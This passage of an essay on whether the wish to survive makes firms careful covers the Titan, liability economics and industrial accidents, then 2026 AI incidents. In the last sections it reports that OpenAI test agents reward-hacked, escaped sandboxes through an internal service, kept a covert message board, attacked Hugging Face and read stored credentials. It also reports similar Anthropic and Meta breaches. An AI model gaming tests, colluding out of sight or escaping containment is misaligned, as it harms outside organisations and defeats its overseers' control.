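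The Titan survived its next two trips to the Titanic, so the delamination was not enough to destroy it. OceanGate then left it uncovered in a car park in St. John's, Newfoundland, where water could have frozen inside the hull and widened the gaps. In 2023 the company towed it through the open ocean instead of carrying it on a ship's deck. The NTSB concluded that the hull suffered more damage sometime before the last dive, but could not identify the cause.

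### Did Rush know the danger?

The simplest explanation is that Rush thought the Titan was safe enough. He is unlikely to have skipped tests to save money if he expected the hull to collapse around him. The Titan had reached the Titanic and returned 13 times, which may have reassured him. But that record was weaker evidence than it looked, because a submersible with a one-in-twenty chance of imploding on each dive would still have about an even chance of surviving 13 in a row. And if each dive does some damage, a long run of successes may mean that the hull is nearly worn out.

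Rush may instead have known that the risk was high and accepted it, as mountaineers do. His company and reputation depended on the Titan, and they may have outweighed his wish to survive. Whichever explanation is right, he took less care than a competent inspector would have demanded.

Rush was risking his own life, which gave him a reason to find out whether the submersible was safe, but he made it harder for others to tell him. OceanGate's first director of engineering said that Rush "wouldn't hire anybody that disagreed with him", and the company dismissed two directors soon after they objected. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that power dynamics and psychological factors hindered the company's handling of risk.

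Personal danger makes some people careful. The same director of engineering refused to dive in the 2018 hull, which he had designed, because he did not trust the crew who would operate it. Paul-Henri Nargeolet, who died with Rush, had made 37 dives to the Titanic and spent 22 years in the French Navy, and few people were better qualified to judge a deep dive. But he could not tell the condition of this hull from his experience with other submersibles.

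OceanGate was one small firm, and we know so much about it because its submersible imploded. Other inventors may have abandoned a dangerous design because they would have had to ride in it, and nobody would have investigated them. Rush may also have been unusually confident, as people who start such companies often are. The case shows that people who risk their own lives can still misjudge the danger. We can't tell from it how often this happens, either among people who run submersibles or among those heads of AI companies who say their work could kill everyone, themselves included.

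### The submersibles that were certified

The NTSB lists nine other active submersibles that can take people below 4,000 metres. They include the US Navy's Alvin, as well as China's Fendouzhe and the American Limiting Factor, which can both reach 11,000 metres. A classification society or a military standard governed the design and operation of each of the nine. The specialists who wrote to Rush in 2018 were proud of their industry's safety record and feared that a single accident would ruin it.

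This comparison favours certification but does not isolate its effect. The nine craft carry only two or three people each, none of them paying passengers, and most deep-diving hulls are metal spheres. A sturdy sphere might well have survived without a certificate. But a classification society would have wanted the kind of tests that OceanGate skipped, however confident Rush was.

Classification societies can approve unusual designs, although Rush could object that such demands stop anyone from trying something new. The societies do not generally approve carbon fibre for submersible hulls, but some have a procedure for unusual materials. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada mentions another submersible, with an acrylic sphere, also an unusual choice, that could dive to 4,000 metres and met a society's requirements. OceanGate also owned a shallower-diving submersible, the Antipodes, that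 remained certified throughout. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard investigation, accepted that inventors need a clearer route to approval and also called for stronger oversight (Otago Daily Times' *Scathing report finds Titan sub disaster was preventable*).

The existing rules had been easy to avoid. International guidelines for passenger submersibles date from 2001, but they bind operators only in countries that have written them into law. In 2026 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended that Canada press for the guidelines to become part of an international convention.

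## How the wish to survive can lower a firm's spending on safety

Stockton Rush skipped tests of the Titan partly because OceanGate was short of money. An accident could destroy the company, but so could running out of cash, and tests used up cash. Economists have worked out that when these two dangers conflict, owners who want their firm to survive will, in some conditions, spend less on safety than owners who give no thought to the firm's future.

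### A firm cannot lose more than it has

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers someone with $30,000 who may cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm. A court can order him to pay for all of it, but it can collect only $30,000. He therefore has no more reason to prevent this accident than one that would do $30,000 of harm. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear power station that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only $100 million.

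Let x be what a firm spends on care and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm H, the best spending for society minimises x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm with assets A, smaller than H, minimises x + p(x)A instead. It gains less from each extra dollar of care, so it spends less, and if its assets are small enough, it spends nothing.

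A precaution might cost $30 million a year and lower the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the disaster would do $10 billion of harm, the precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm a year and is worth buying. But a firm with only $1 billion to lose saves itself an expected $5 million a year, so it declines. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had more than $6 billion to lose.

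This calculation assumes strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. A firm that buys the precaution is then not liable, so it compares the $30 million cost with the full 1 percent chance of losing what it has. Any firm with more than $3 billion at stake would now buy the precaution, though the firm with $1 billion would still decline. Shavell concluded that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence.

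A lack of money can also make precautions cheaper for a firm. The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that if an accident bankrupts the firm, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims, so the firm is no worse off for having spent it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an article mainly about insuring AI developers, notes that this effect is small when accidents are rare. In the example, it would lower the real cost of the $30 million precaution by about $150,000.

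A firm that could never pay for the whole harm has little reason to buy insurance. If the man with $30,000 insured himself against the full $100,000 harm, seven-tenths of his premium would cover the $70,000 that he would never have to pay anyway. A government can make insurance compulsory, and this works well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. But an insurer may not be able to tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators. The utility may then take even less care than it would without insurance, because it no longer risks its own assets.

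Lenders can also make a borrower more careful if they share its liability. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, studied an American law that made lenders less responsible for cleaning up polluted property that borrowers had pledged as security. The borrowers then committed about 18 percent more environmental violations, and the effect was stronger among firms close to bankruptcy.

### Two ways to go bankrupt

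When a firm goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric included this loss in a 2017 model, which Trout describes. In the model, a firm can go bankrupt because it has to pay for an accident or because its ordinary business does badly. Spending on safety makes the first kind of bankruptcy less likely and the second more likely.

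Suppose the future profits of the firm in the example are worth $7 billion to its owners. A disaster would now cost them $8 billion instead of $1 billion. The precaution saves them $40 million a year and costs $30 million, so they buy it. People who trust firms to avoid disaster on their own have a firm like this in mind.

Such owners may spend too much on safety. If the accident would do only $1 billion of harm, just enough to bankrupt the firm, halving the chance of an accident would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year. The owners would still pay $30 million for the precaution to protect their future profits. A firm rich enough to pay for the accident and stay in business would not buy the precaution, and Evans and Gilpatric use such a firm as their standard of efficient care.

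The result changes if the precaution weakens the firm against its rivals, for example by delaying a product or using up the cash it needs to match a price cut. Suppose this adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance that rivals will ruin the firm. The owners would lose $8 billion in that case too, so the added risk costs them $40 million a year, and the full cost of the precaution rises to $70 million. They decline it, even though they understand the danger and would lose everything in a disaster.

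The owners would make the same choice even if they had more to lose. Let a be the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of ruin by accident, r the amount by which it raises the chance of ruin by rivals, S what the owners would lose in either kind of ruin, and c the precaution's direct cost. The owners buy the precaution only if (a − r) × S is greater than c. In the example, a and r are equal, so the left side is zero however large S is. If r is larger than a, owners with more to lose have more reason to refuse.

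The wish to survive can therefore make a firm less careful than Shavell's model predicts. If the precaution cost only $3 million, a firm that considered only its $1 billion of assets and the risk of an accident would buy it, because it would save $5 million. The owners with $8 billion at stake would still refuse, because the risk from rivals would bring the cost to $43 million and the saving would be only $40 million. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, too, when poor profits are the main threat to a firm, its care falls below even the judgment-proof level.

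If every rival had to buy the same precaution, none could gain an advantage by skipping it. The extra $40 million would disappear, and the owners would be willing to pay the $30 million. They might therefore support a rule requiring a precaution they would not buy on their own. A firm with only $1 billion at stake would still lose $25 million a year by obeying, so someone would have to enforce the rule.

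Evans and Gilpatric preferred to require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout objects that this would bring weak firms closer to losing the right to operate, which could add to the financial distress that made them careless. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such requirements may also shut out some firms that ought to be allowed to operate.

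### Accidents at firms short of money

If the model is right, firms should have more accidents when their profits are poor. Rose (1990) tested this in *Profitability and Product Quality*, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher could expect 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

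To test whether good management explained both profits and safety, Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, and the link between the two became stronger. It was most pronounced among the smaller airlines, while profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Rose suggested that the FAA may have supervised the largest airlines more tightly, leaving them less freedom to cut safety in a bad year. If so, outside inspection protected their passengers when the airlines were in financial trouble.

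A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this result. According to Brigham Young University, which announced the study, airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. They seem to have been least safe when they were close to their profit targets, perhaps because a manager who is slightly short can reach the target with a few small cuts. Under the survival model, we would expect the most accidents at the airlines in the deepest financial trouble.

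The evidence from factories and other workplaces is also mixed. *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety* (Filer and Golbe, 2003) used federal safety records from thirteen large American industries between 1972 and 1987. Higher operating margins went with safer workplaces only among firms with the lowest margins. This fits the model, since a firm far from bankruptcy doesn't have to choose between safety and survival. But among low-margin firms, those with more debt had safer workplaces, even though debt brings a firm closer to bankruptcy.

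Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found the opposite for debt. They studied injuries at American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 and compared each workplace with itself over time. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large but not unusual amount, its injuries rose by about 5.6 percent the following year. Cohn and Wardlaw pointed out that Filer and Golbe had used a small sample and counted violations of safety rules, not injuries. A firm may save money in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule.

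Firms with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked at three events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. The results were broadly consistent, and a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowered injury rates by roughly a tenth.

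These were mostly everyday injuries such as falls and strains, and BP's record shows that such injuries can reveal little about the risk of an explosion. Pollution is closer to what the models describe, because most of the harm falls on outsiders. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed about 350 American firms that all eventually declared bankruptcy. The rate at which they released pollutants above their permitted limits rose by 50 percent as bankruptcy approached, then fell back to its earlier level after they filed.

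Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found more spills at firms whose cash flow was low that year or earlier. Spills were unrelated to future cash flow, which suggests that the cash shortages came before the spills rather than resulting from them. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (2024) reports that distressed firms pollute more intensively, particularly where the risk of environmental liability is high. A firm that mainly feared being ruined by liability would be more careful in those places.

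All this makes it fairly likely that financial trouble reduces care, but the reason is less certain. Owners may be giving up safety to help the firm survive, as in Evans and Gilpatric's model. Or they may want to pay for a precaution but be unable to borrow the money, or no longer care because the firm has almost nothing left to lose. Rose said her data could not separate such explanations. In any of these cases, a firm may cut its protection against disaster when its survival is most in doubt.

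### Managers who leave before the disaster

Owners may hold a firm for decades, but the managers who set its safety budget often leave much sooner. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a manager who stays five years has about a 95 percent chance of leaving before it happens. If he skips the precaution, which costs $30 million a year, he will have saved $150 million by then. A successor will probably have to deal with the disaster, and the manager who skipped the precaution may keep his bonuses, as the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman did.

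The share price rarely corrects this, because investors rarely know which precautions a firm has skipped. Boeing's shares rose between the two 737 MAX crashes, although the planes were still flying with the faulty software. If investors could see that a manager had skipped a valuable precaution, they would pay less for the shares at once, and a manager who owned shares would lose money long before any disaster.

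Safety spending is also easy to cut. Cohn and Wardlaw note that its benefits arrive slowly, and that serious accidents are so rare that managers find it hard to show investors what the spending achieved. Companies generally do not track how much they spend on safety. Safety specialists repeatedly told Cohn and Wardlaw that budgets were an obstacle, and a plant may cut safety spending to meet its cost target for the year. For example, Cohn and Wardlaw say investigators partly blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on a decision not to replace a worn valve.

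Debt may shorten managers' horizons further, because a firm has to make its next interest payment whatever happens in twenty years. *Managerial Time Horizons and the Decision to Put Operational Workers at Risk*, by Pagell, Wiengarten and colleagues, draws on earlier research which found that rising debt makes managers concentrate on short-term financial goals. The paper suggests that this might lead them to put both workers and the firm at long-term risk.

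Rush was a founder, and a founder who expects to run his company for life has a longer time horizon than a hired manager, but Rush was also short of money.

### What the models leave out

Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, so they treated safety purely as a cost. But an airline or carmaker can win customers by being safer, so competition may push it to take more care. They also assumed that a firm's profits cluster around one most likely level. A firm that stakes everything on a new product may instead expect either a big success or a failure, with little in between. Trout notes that in such cases a firm with more assets may take more care or less, depending on how much it has.

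Both models also assume that the firm knows how likely an accident is. Suppose the owners with $8 billion at stake face no threat from rivals but think the danger is a tenth of its true size. They would believe that the precaution lowers the yearly risk from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent and saves them only $4 million, so they would refuse to pay $30 million for it. They would pay if they had ten times as much at stake, but few firms have $80 billion to lose. If disaster myopia had reduced their estimate to zero, they would refuse however much they had at stake.

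Finally, both models treat a firm as a single person who knows everything that anyone in it knows, so neither can explain why Babcock & Wilcox never passed on its own engineer's warning. That warning could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

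## What the accident cases share and where they differ

As at Babcock & Wilcox, someone had noticed the danger, or a large part of it, before most of the accidents, but the people who could have acted either never heard the warning or did not believe it. The cases differ more in who stood to lose and in what discouraged caution.

| Case | Who knew of the danger | Who would bear the loss | What discouraged caution | Outside check | Did the firm survive? |
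|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks, 2008 | Few people, though one senior figure at Citigroup warned about bad loans | Shareholders, taxpayers, homeowners and workers | Rivals ready to take the business, and fees based on volume | Regulators who left their powers unused | Lehman and Bear Stearns collapsed; the government saved Citigroup and AIG |
| BP, 2010 | Halliburton had the bad cement tests, and Transocean knew of a similar near miss | BP, the rig's crew and the Gulf coast | A late well that was over budget | A regulator that approved changes quickly | Yes |
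| Boeing, 2018–19 | Some engineers and test pilots but not, he said, the chief project engineer | Passengers, crews and Boeing | Competition from Airbus, and a rebate promised to Southwest | The FAA, which relied on Boeing's employees | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Engineers at the manufacturer, but not the plant's owner | The owner, its insurers and people nearby | Very little | The NRC, which was slow to hear its own inspector | Yes, narrowly |
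| Chernobyl, 1986 | The designers, but not the operators | Workers, the public and the Soviet state | Demand for electricity | A weak state regulator | Not a private firm |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Senior managers, who had read a disputed forecast | TEPCO, evacuees and taxpayers | Cost, and fear of having to stop the reactors | A regulator that deferred to the companies | Yes, with public money |
| Titan, 2023 | The chief executive, who discounted the warnings | The chief executive and four others on board | Shortage of money | None, because OceanGate avoided inspection | No |

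A firm's interest in survival can replace outside rules only if the firm sees the danger, the people who decide bear the loss, that loss is large enough relative to the total harm, and caution does not put the firm behind its rivals.

None of these organisations saw its danger clearly. Citigroup's leaders thought their riskiest assets were safe. At Macondo, Boeing, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the people who understood part of the danger did not make the final decision. TEPCO's executives and Stockton Rush heard the warnings but were not convinced.

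Many of the people who made the decisions also bore little of the loss. The top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman had already taken fortunes out of their firms, and BP's engineers on shore were safe from an explosion. But Rush was on board the Titan, and the men who misread the pressure test at Macondo were on the rig.

Each firm bore only part of the total harm, but this may have mattered less than one would expect. Another day's work at Macondo, simulator training for MAX pilots and a page of instructions for reactor operators would all have been cheap compared with what the accidents cost the companies. Bearing only part of the harm probably mattered more for the banks, which would have had to give up a lot of profit to be safe.

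The banks and Boeing risked losing business to rivals if they were more cautious. Competition hardly explains the other cases, since BP would not have lost its well to Shell if the cement had needed another day.

A firm that sees a fatal danger and wants to survive will usually avoid it, leaving no accident to study. We should therefore expect that in nearly every accident, the firm overlooked the danger. The table suggests that few of these disasters were deliberate gambles, but it doesn't show how often firms overlook a danger.

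### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents will happen even if everyone does their job well. He developed the theory after Three Mile Island and summarised it in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. The theory applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned, as can happen when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one process to warm another. In a tightly coupled system, each failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

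A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if one teacher is ill, another can take the class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If it breaks, everyone understands what is happening, though nobody can stop it. Perrow thought nuclear plants were both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures would eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. He called such accidents "normal" because the system makes them inevitable, although they may be very rare. He counted four failures at Three Mile Island, any of which the operators could easily have handled on its own.

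Better management cannot easily solve this problem. A failure that spreads quickly needs central control, while a puzzling one needs people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening, and an organisation can hardly provide both at once. Perrow therefore wanted society to redesign, shrink or abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people in one accident. If he is right, neither a firm's desire to survive nor ordinary regulation gives it much protection, though a ban would.

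Few of the accidents in the table fit the theory. In a true normal accident nobody does anything seriously wrong, and Perrow himself says that Chernobyl was clearly avoidable. The Titan had a badly made hull, MCAS relied on a single sensor, and one flood disabled most of Fukushima's generators. Even Three Mile Island is a doubtful fit. Babcock & Wilcox had already seen steam mislead operators at Davis-Besse, though Perrow writes that the designers had not imagined this could happen. The financial crisis may be the closest match, since losses spread quickly among banks through contracts that few people understood. But the banks had also made a serious mistake by choosing to borrow enormous sums.

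Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that Perrow is too pessimistic. They agree with him that backup devices add complexity and can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added to Michigan's Fermi reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can make a system simpler or separate its parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Engineers can also give a ship lifeboats without predicting every way it might sink.

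Perrow's account of avoidable accidents fits the table better. He attributes them to pressure to produce, investigations that blame operators instead of managers, and companies' ability to pass the cost to the public. One of his examples is a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), which might be expected to have an unusually strong interest in preventing fires. It found that it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by choosing its risks carefully, so it cut its team of property inspectors and encouraged those who remained to accept riskier buildings. More of the buildings burned, but the currency profits more than covered the claims.

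### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. NASA had no shareholders, but it had to justify its budget, which was easier the more often the shuttle flew.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had been eroding them for years. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found this damage on 14 of the 24 earlier missions, including nine of the last ten. NASA classed the O-rings as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. This should have stopped launches until someone solved the problem, but managers kept waiving the restriction because earlier flights had returned safely. Engineers had also added heat-resistant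 putty, and their repeated fixes seemed to work, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in the forecast cold of about −1°C. They did not have enough tests to show whether the seals worked below 12°C, but managers did not consider this a good enough reason to wait. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof, because engineers now had to show that the shuttle was unsafe to fly rather than that it was safe. The FAA made a similar demand after the first 737 MAX crash.

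The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision for her 1996 book and concluded that it was a mistake, not misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* describes how errors she found in the documentary record led her to revise the accepted history. She called the gradual process she discovered the normalization of deviance. Engineers see an unexpected fault, study it and decide that the next flight can go ahead. When the shuttle returns, they come to expect the fault. They then compare any worse damage with what they recently accepted instead of with the original standard. One manager later explained that "there was no significant difference in risk from previous launches".

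NASA's engineers got used to the damage because they kept seeing and measuring it, whereas in disaster myopia people forget a danger because nothing happens. NASA repeated this pattern with Columbia, which it lost in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's wing. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions, and months before the accident NASA had reclassified the problem as less serious.

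Normalization of deviance fits the Titan well. *Lessons from the Titan submersible* (Bakhtiari, 2023) applied the idea less than two months after the implosion, before investigators had published the evidence that Rush kept diving after a loud bang from the hull. The idea also fits Davis-Besse, where staff learned to ignore acid on the reactor's lid. But it does not explain most of the cases in the table. MCAS was new, so nobody had years to get used to its faults before the first crash. Chernobyl's designers discovered the control rod problem and apparently forgot it. TEPCO had a forecast of a large tsunami, but no history of small, harmless floods.

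Another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", fits more of the cases. It means that dividing work among departments and ranks keeps information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything. Halliburton's cement test results, Boeing's ten-second test result and Bert Dunn's memo about reactor operators all failed to reach someone who could have used them. Boeing also concealed things deliberately, so structural secrecy only partly explains its case.

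Vaughan and Perrow disagree about the Challenger accident. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson's critical review of Vaughan's book, quotes her as writing that it "can justifiably be classed as a normal accident". Perrow says that large mistakes caused it and that NASA could clearly have avoided it.

### What 33 studies can show

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed how researchers had used the idea of normalization of deviance in dangerous industries. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers and kept 33. Fourteen were about healthcare, nine about energy and chemical processing, and the rest about aviation, railways, firefighting, food production or industry in general. The reviewers left out finance because it lacks obvious physical dangers, so the review provides no evidence on whether the idea applies to banks.

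One researcher extracted and coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven themes, including pressure to produce, leadership, culture and the absence of bad consequences. Some of the papers also suggested that a new safeguard can make people less careful, because they treat it as a solution instead of a last defence. OceanGate may have made this mistake with the microphones that were supposed to warn of a failing hull.

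Barkett and colleagues claim too much when they cite the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry it examined. The reviewers searched for papers that mentioned normalization of deviance or a close equivalent, so it is unsurprising that they found it in every industry. Most of the papers discussed concepts or reused existing data, and the reviewers call their model "preliminary and untested". The review shows that specialists in many fields find the idea useful, but it cannot show how often organisations drift this way or how often the drift ends in disaster.

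### The accidents that did not happen

Every case in the table ended in disaster, but disasters are much rarer than the faults that can cause them. Perrow points out that investigators blame the conditions they find at a plant that exploded, but nobody looks for plants that had the same conditions and never exploded. He reports an official count of 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly as the one at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people. None was, because the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing.

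Dulac and colleagues say that organisations should be compared by their accident rates. In the early 1980s, large American airlines had a little over three accidents per million flights, according to Rose's data. About two decades later, Perrow wrote that the rate had fallen and that flying on a commercial airline was safer than being at home. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. By these measures, the accidents in the table are rare exceptions.

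The clean reactor record does not rule out a worrying meltdown rate. Even if one reactor melted down every 1,300 reactor-years on average, a record this clean would occur by chance about one time in twenty. At that rate, a country with a hundred reactors would have a meltdown every 13 years on average. Airlines make millions of flights, so we know their accident rate much more accurately.

Both industries also have powerful regulators, and the nuclear companies police one another through INPO, so their good records cannot show that firms would be as careful if left alone. Vaughan later studied air traffic control as her "negative case", an organisation that mostly gets things right, according to a 2024 note on her work in *Sociologica*. But air traffic control's main purpose is safety, so its staff do not face the same conflict between safety and profit.

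Banking is different because so many firms went wrong at once that nobody had to search for unusual failures to find examples. The debt crisis of 1982 hit most of the largest American banks, and the crisis of 2008 hit banks on both sides of the Atlantic.

The cases therefore show that an interest in survival does not always make a firm careful enough, but they do not rule out that it usually does. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage a single failure can do. A country can recover from the loss of an airliner, but it may not want to accept the same odds of a failure that could kill millions.

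### Were the firms ever in danger?

BP and Boeing are still in business, as are several of the banks. Perhaps their survival was never at stake, in which case their cases aren't evidence of how a firm behaves when it is.

This objection is strongest for Boeing, which absorbed a loss of nearly $19 billion. It is weaker for BP, which could not borrow for a time, and for the owner of Three Mile Island, which nearly went bankrupt. Citigroup, AIG and TEPCO needed public money. Lehman, Bear Stearns and OceanGate did not survive as independent businesses, and their leaders had not been noticeably more careful than the other companies' leaders.

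Even if BP and Boeing were never in danger of collapse, they had tens of billions of dollars to lose, which should have been enough to make them pay for a day's delay or some pilot training. People may take more care when they might lose everything, but the Titan is a counterexample, and a firm that also fears that its rivals will ruin it may not become more careful as it has more to lose.

The objection also weakens the claim it is meant to defend. If a company can survive an accident that kills 346 people, its interest in survival gives it little reason to prevent one. That interest could then replace rules only for disasters large enough to destroy the company, and governments would want to prevent many smaller ones too.

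### Warnings that became clear afterwards

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that people knew about the risks behind disasters such as Challenger, Chernobyl and Fukushima well beforehand. But investigators can nearly always find a warning after an accident. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on patient safety, calls this a "seemingly universal truth" about major accidents. If every accident has warnings, finding them tells us little unless we also know how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident.

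According to Dulac and colleagues, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time that allowed the shuttle to fly with unresolved problems in critical parts. The O-rings look like an obvious danger now, but a manager who refused to fly with any such problem would never have launched. Official judgments can also change quickly after an accident. Perrow describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before an accident and called an accident waiting to happen when they returned.

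Allowing for hindsight therefore weakens the case against TEPCO and against NASA, whose engineers had too little data about the cold. It excuses Boeing and Chernobyl's designers less, because they had test results rather than forecasts. Babcock & Wilcox only had to settle an engineering question that one of its own experts had asked. It could have done so without knowing which warnings would come true, even if it received many worrying memos besides Dunn's that led to nothing.

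## AI developers in 2026: incidents, pauses and voluntary pledges

Frontier AI developers have not had an accident as deadly as those at Macondo or Chernobyl. But in July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, weeks after some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble. OpenAI then twice paused training some of its most advanced models and joined its main American rivals in signing the White House accord. These companies' actions are some evidence of how much care a developer takes after a serious incident.

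### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had deliberately given them fewer safeguards than its public products. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to keep it away from the internet and the other agents.

The agents got around both restrictions. They used an internal service, meant for installing software at OpenAI, to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never planned to release.

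The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. Developers call this reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its makers did not intend. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but some kept looking for a way to cheat because they had read online that the test also checked how they had got it. OpenAI's version had no such check.

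The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool meant to detect intruders. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

OpenAI asked two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), wrote that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 had joined the attack. The agents had taken less than four hours to find a general way to cheat,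 then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

### What OpenAI's staff had seen

The first agent left a message on 12 May, two months before the break-in. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents using the board to move through the company's network, and decided the test did not need to stop.

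On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The company then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

According to OpenAI, the people in charge of the July repair did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Another team had seen part of the reason the service might break down again. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy.

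OpenAI acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Most security alerts presumably come to nothing, but the staff who handled the 27 June alert had already found agents doing something OpenAI had tried to prevent. OpenAI would probably have lost little by stopping the test, since it could have run it again later.

OpenAI's training had also made the problem worse. During one training run, agents increasingly probed their environment for weaknesses when their normal tools failed, and some earned rewards for it. One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. The company had not noticed how far the behaviour had spread.

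Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled. OpenAI had taken nine days to discover its role, but it then told the public quickly, on 21 July.

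OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. The outside investigators could not check all of it, because OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings of May and June came before that period, so the public account of how staff handled them comes mainly from OpenAI. METR has since asked for independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data.

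### Anthropic, Meta and a growing count

Other developers have disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 30 July, Anthropic announced breaches of three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured tests behind them dated back to April, so Anthropic may have taken about three months to discover or disclose the earliest breach. Meta has also disclosed a test in which its model reached outside systems.

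Both companies disclosed their breaches in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. The timing suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment prompted them to search their records, or to publish what they had already found. They deserve credit for doing so, though each had less to lose by admitting a breach after a rival had admitted a bigger one.

Nobody has a reliable total of incidents involving AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".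 These figures cannot be added together because they are counts of different things. We also cannot say how often a test goes wrong without knowing how many tests the companies ran.

### OpenAI's pauses

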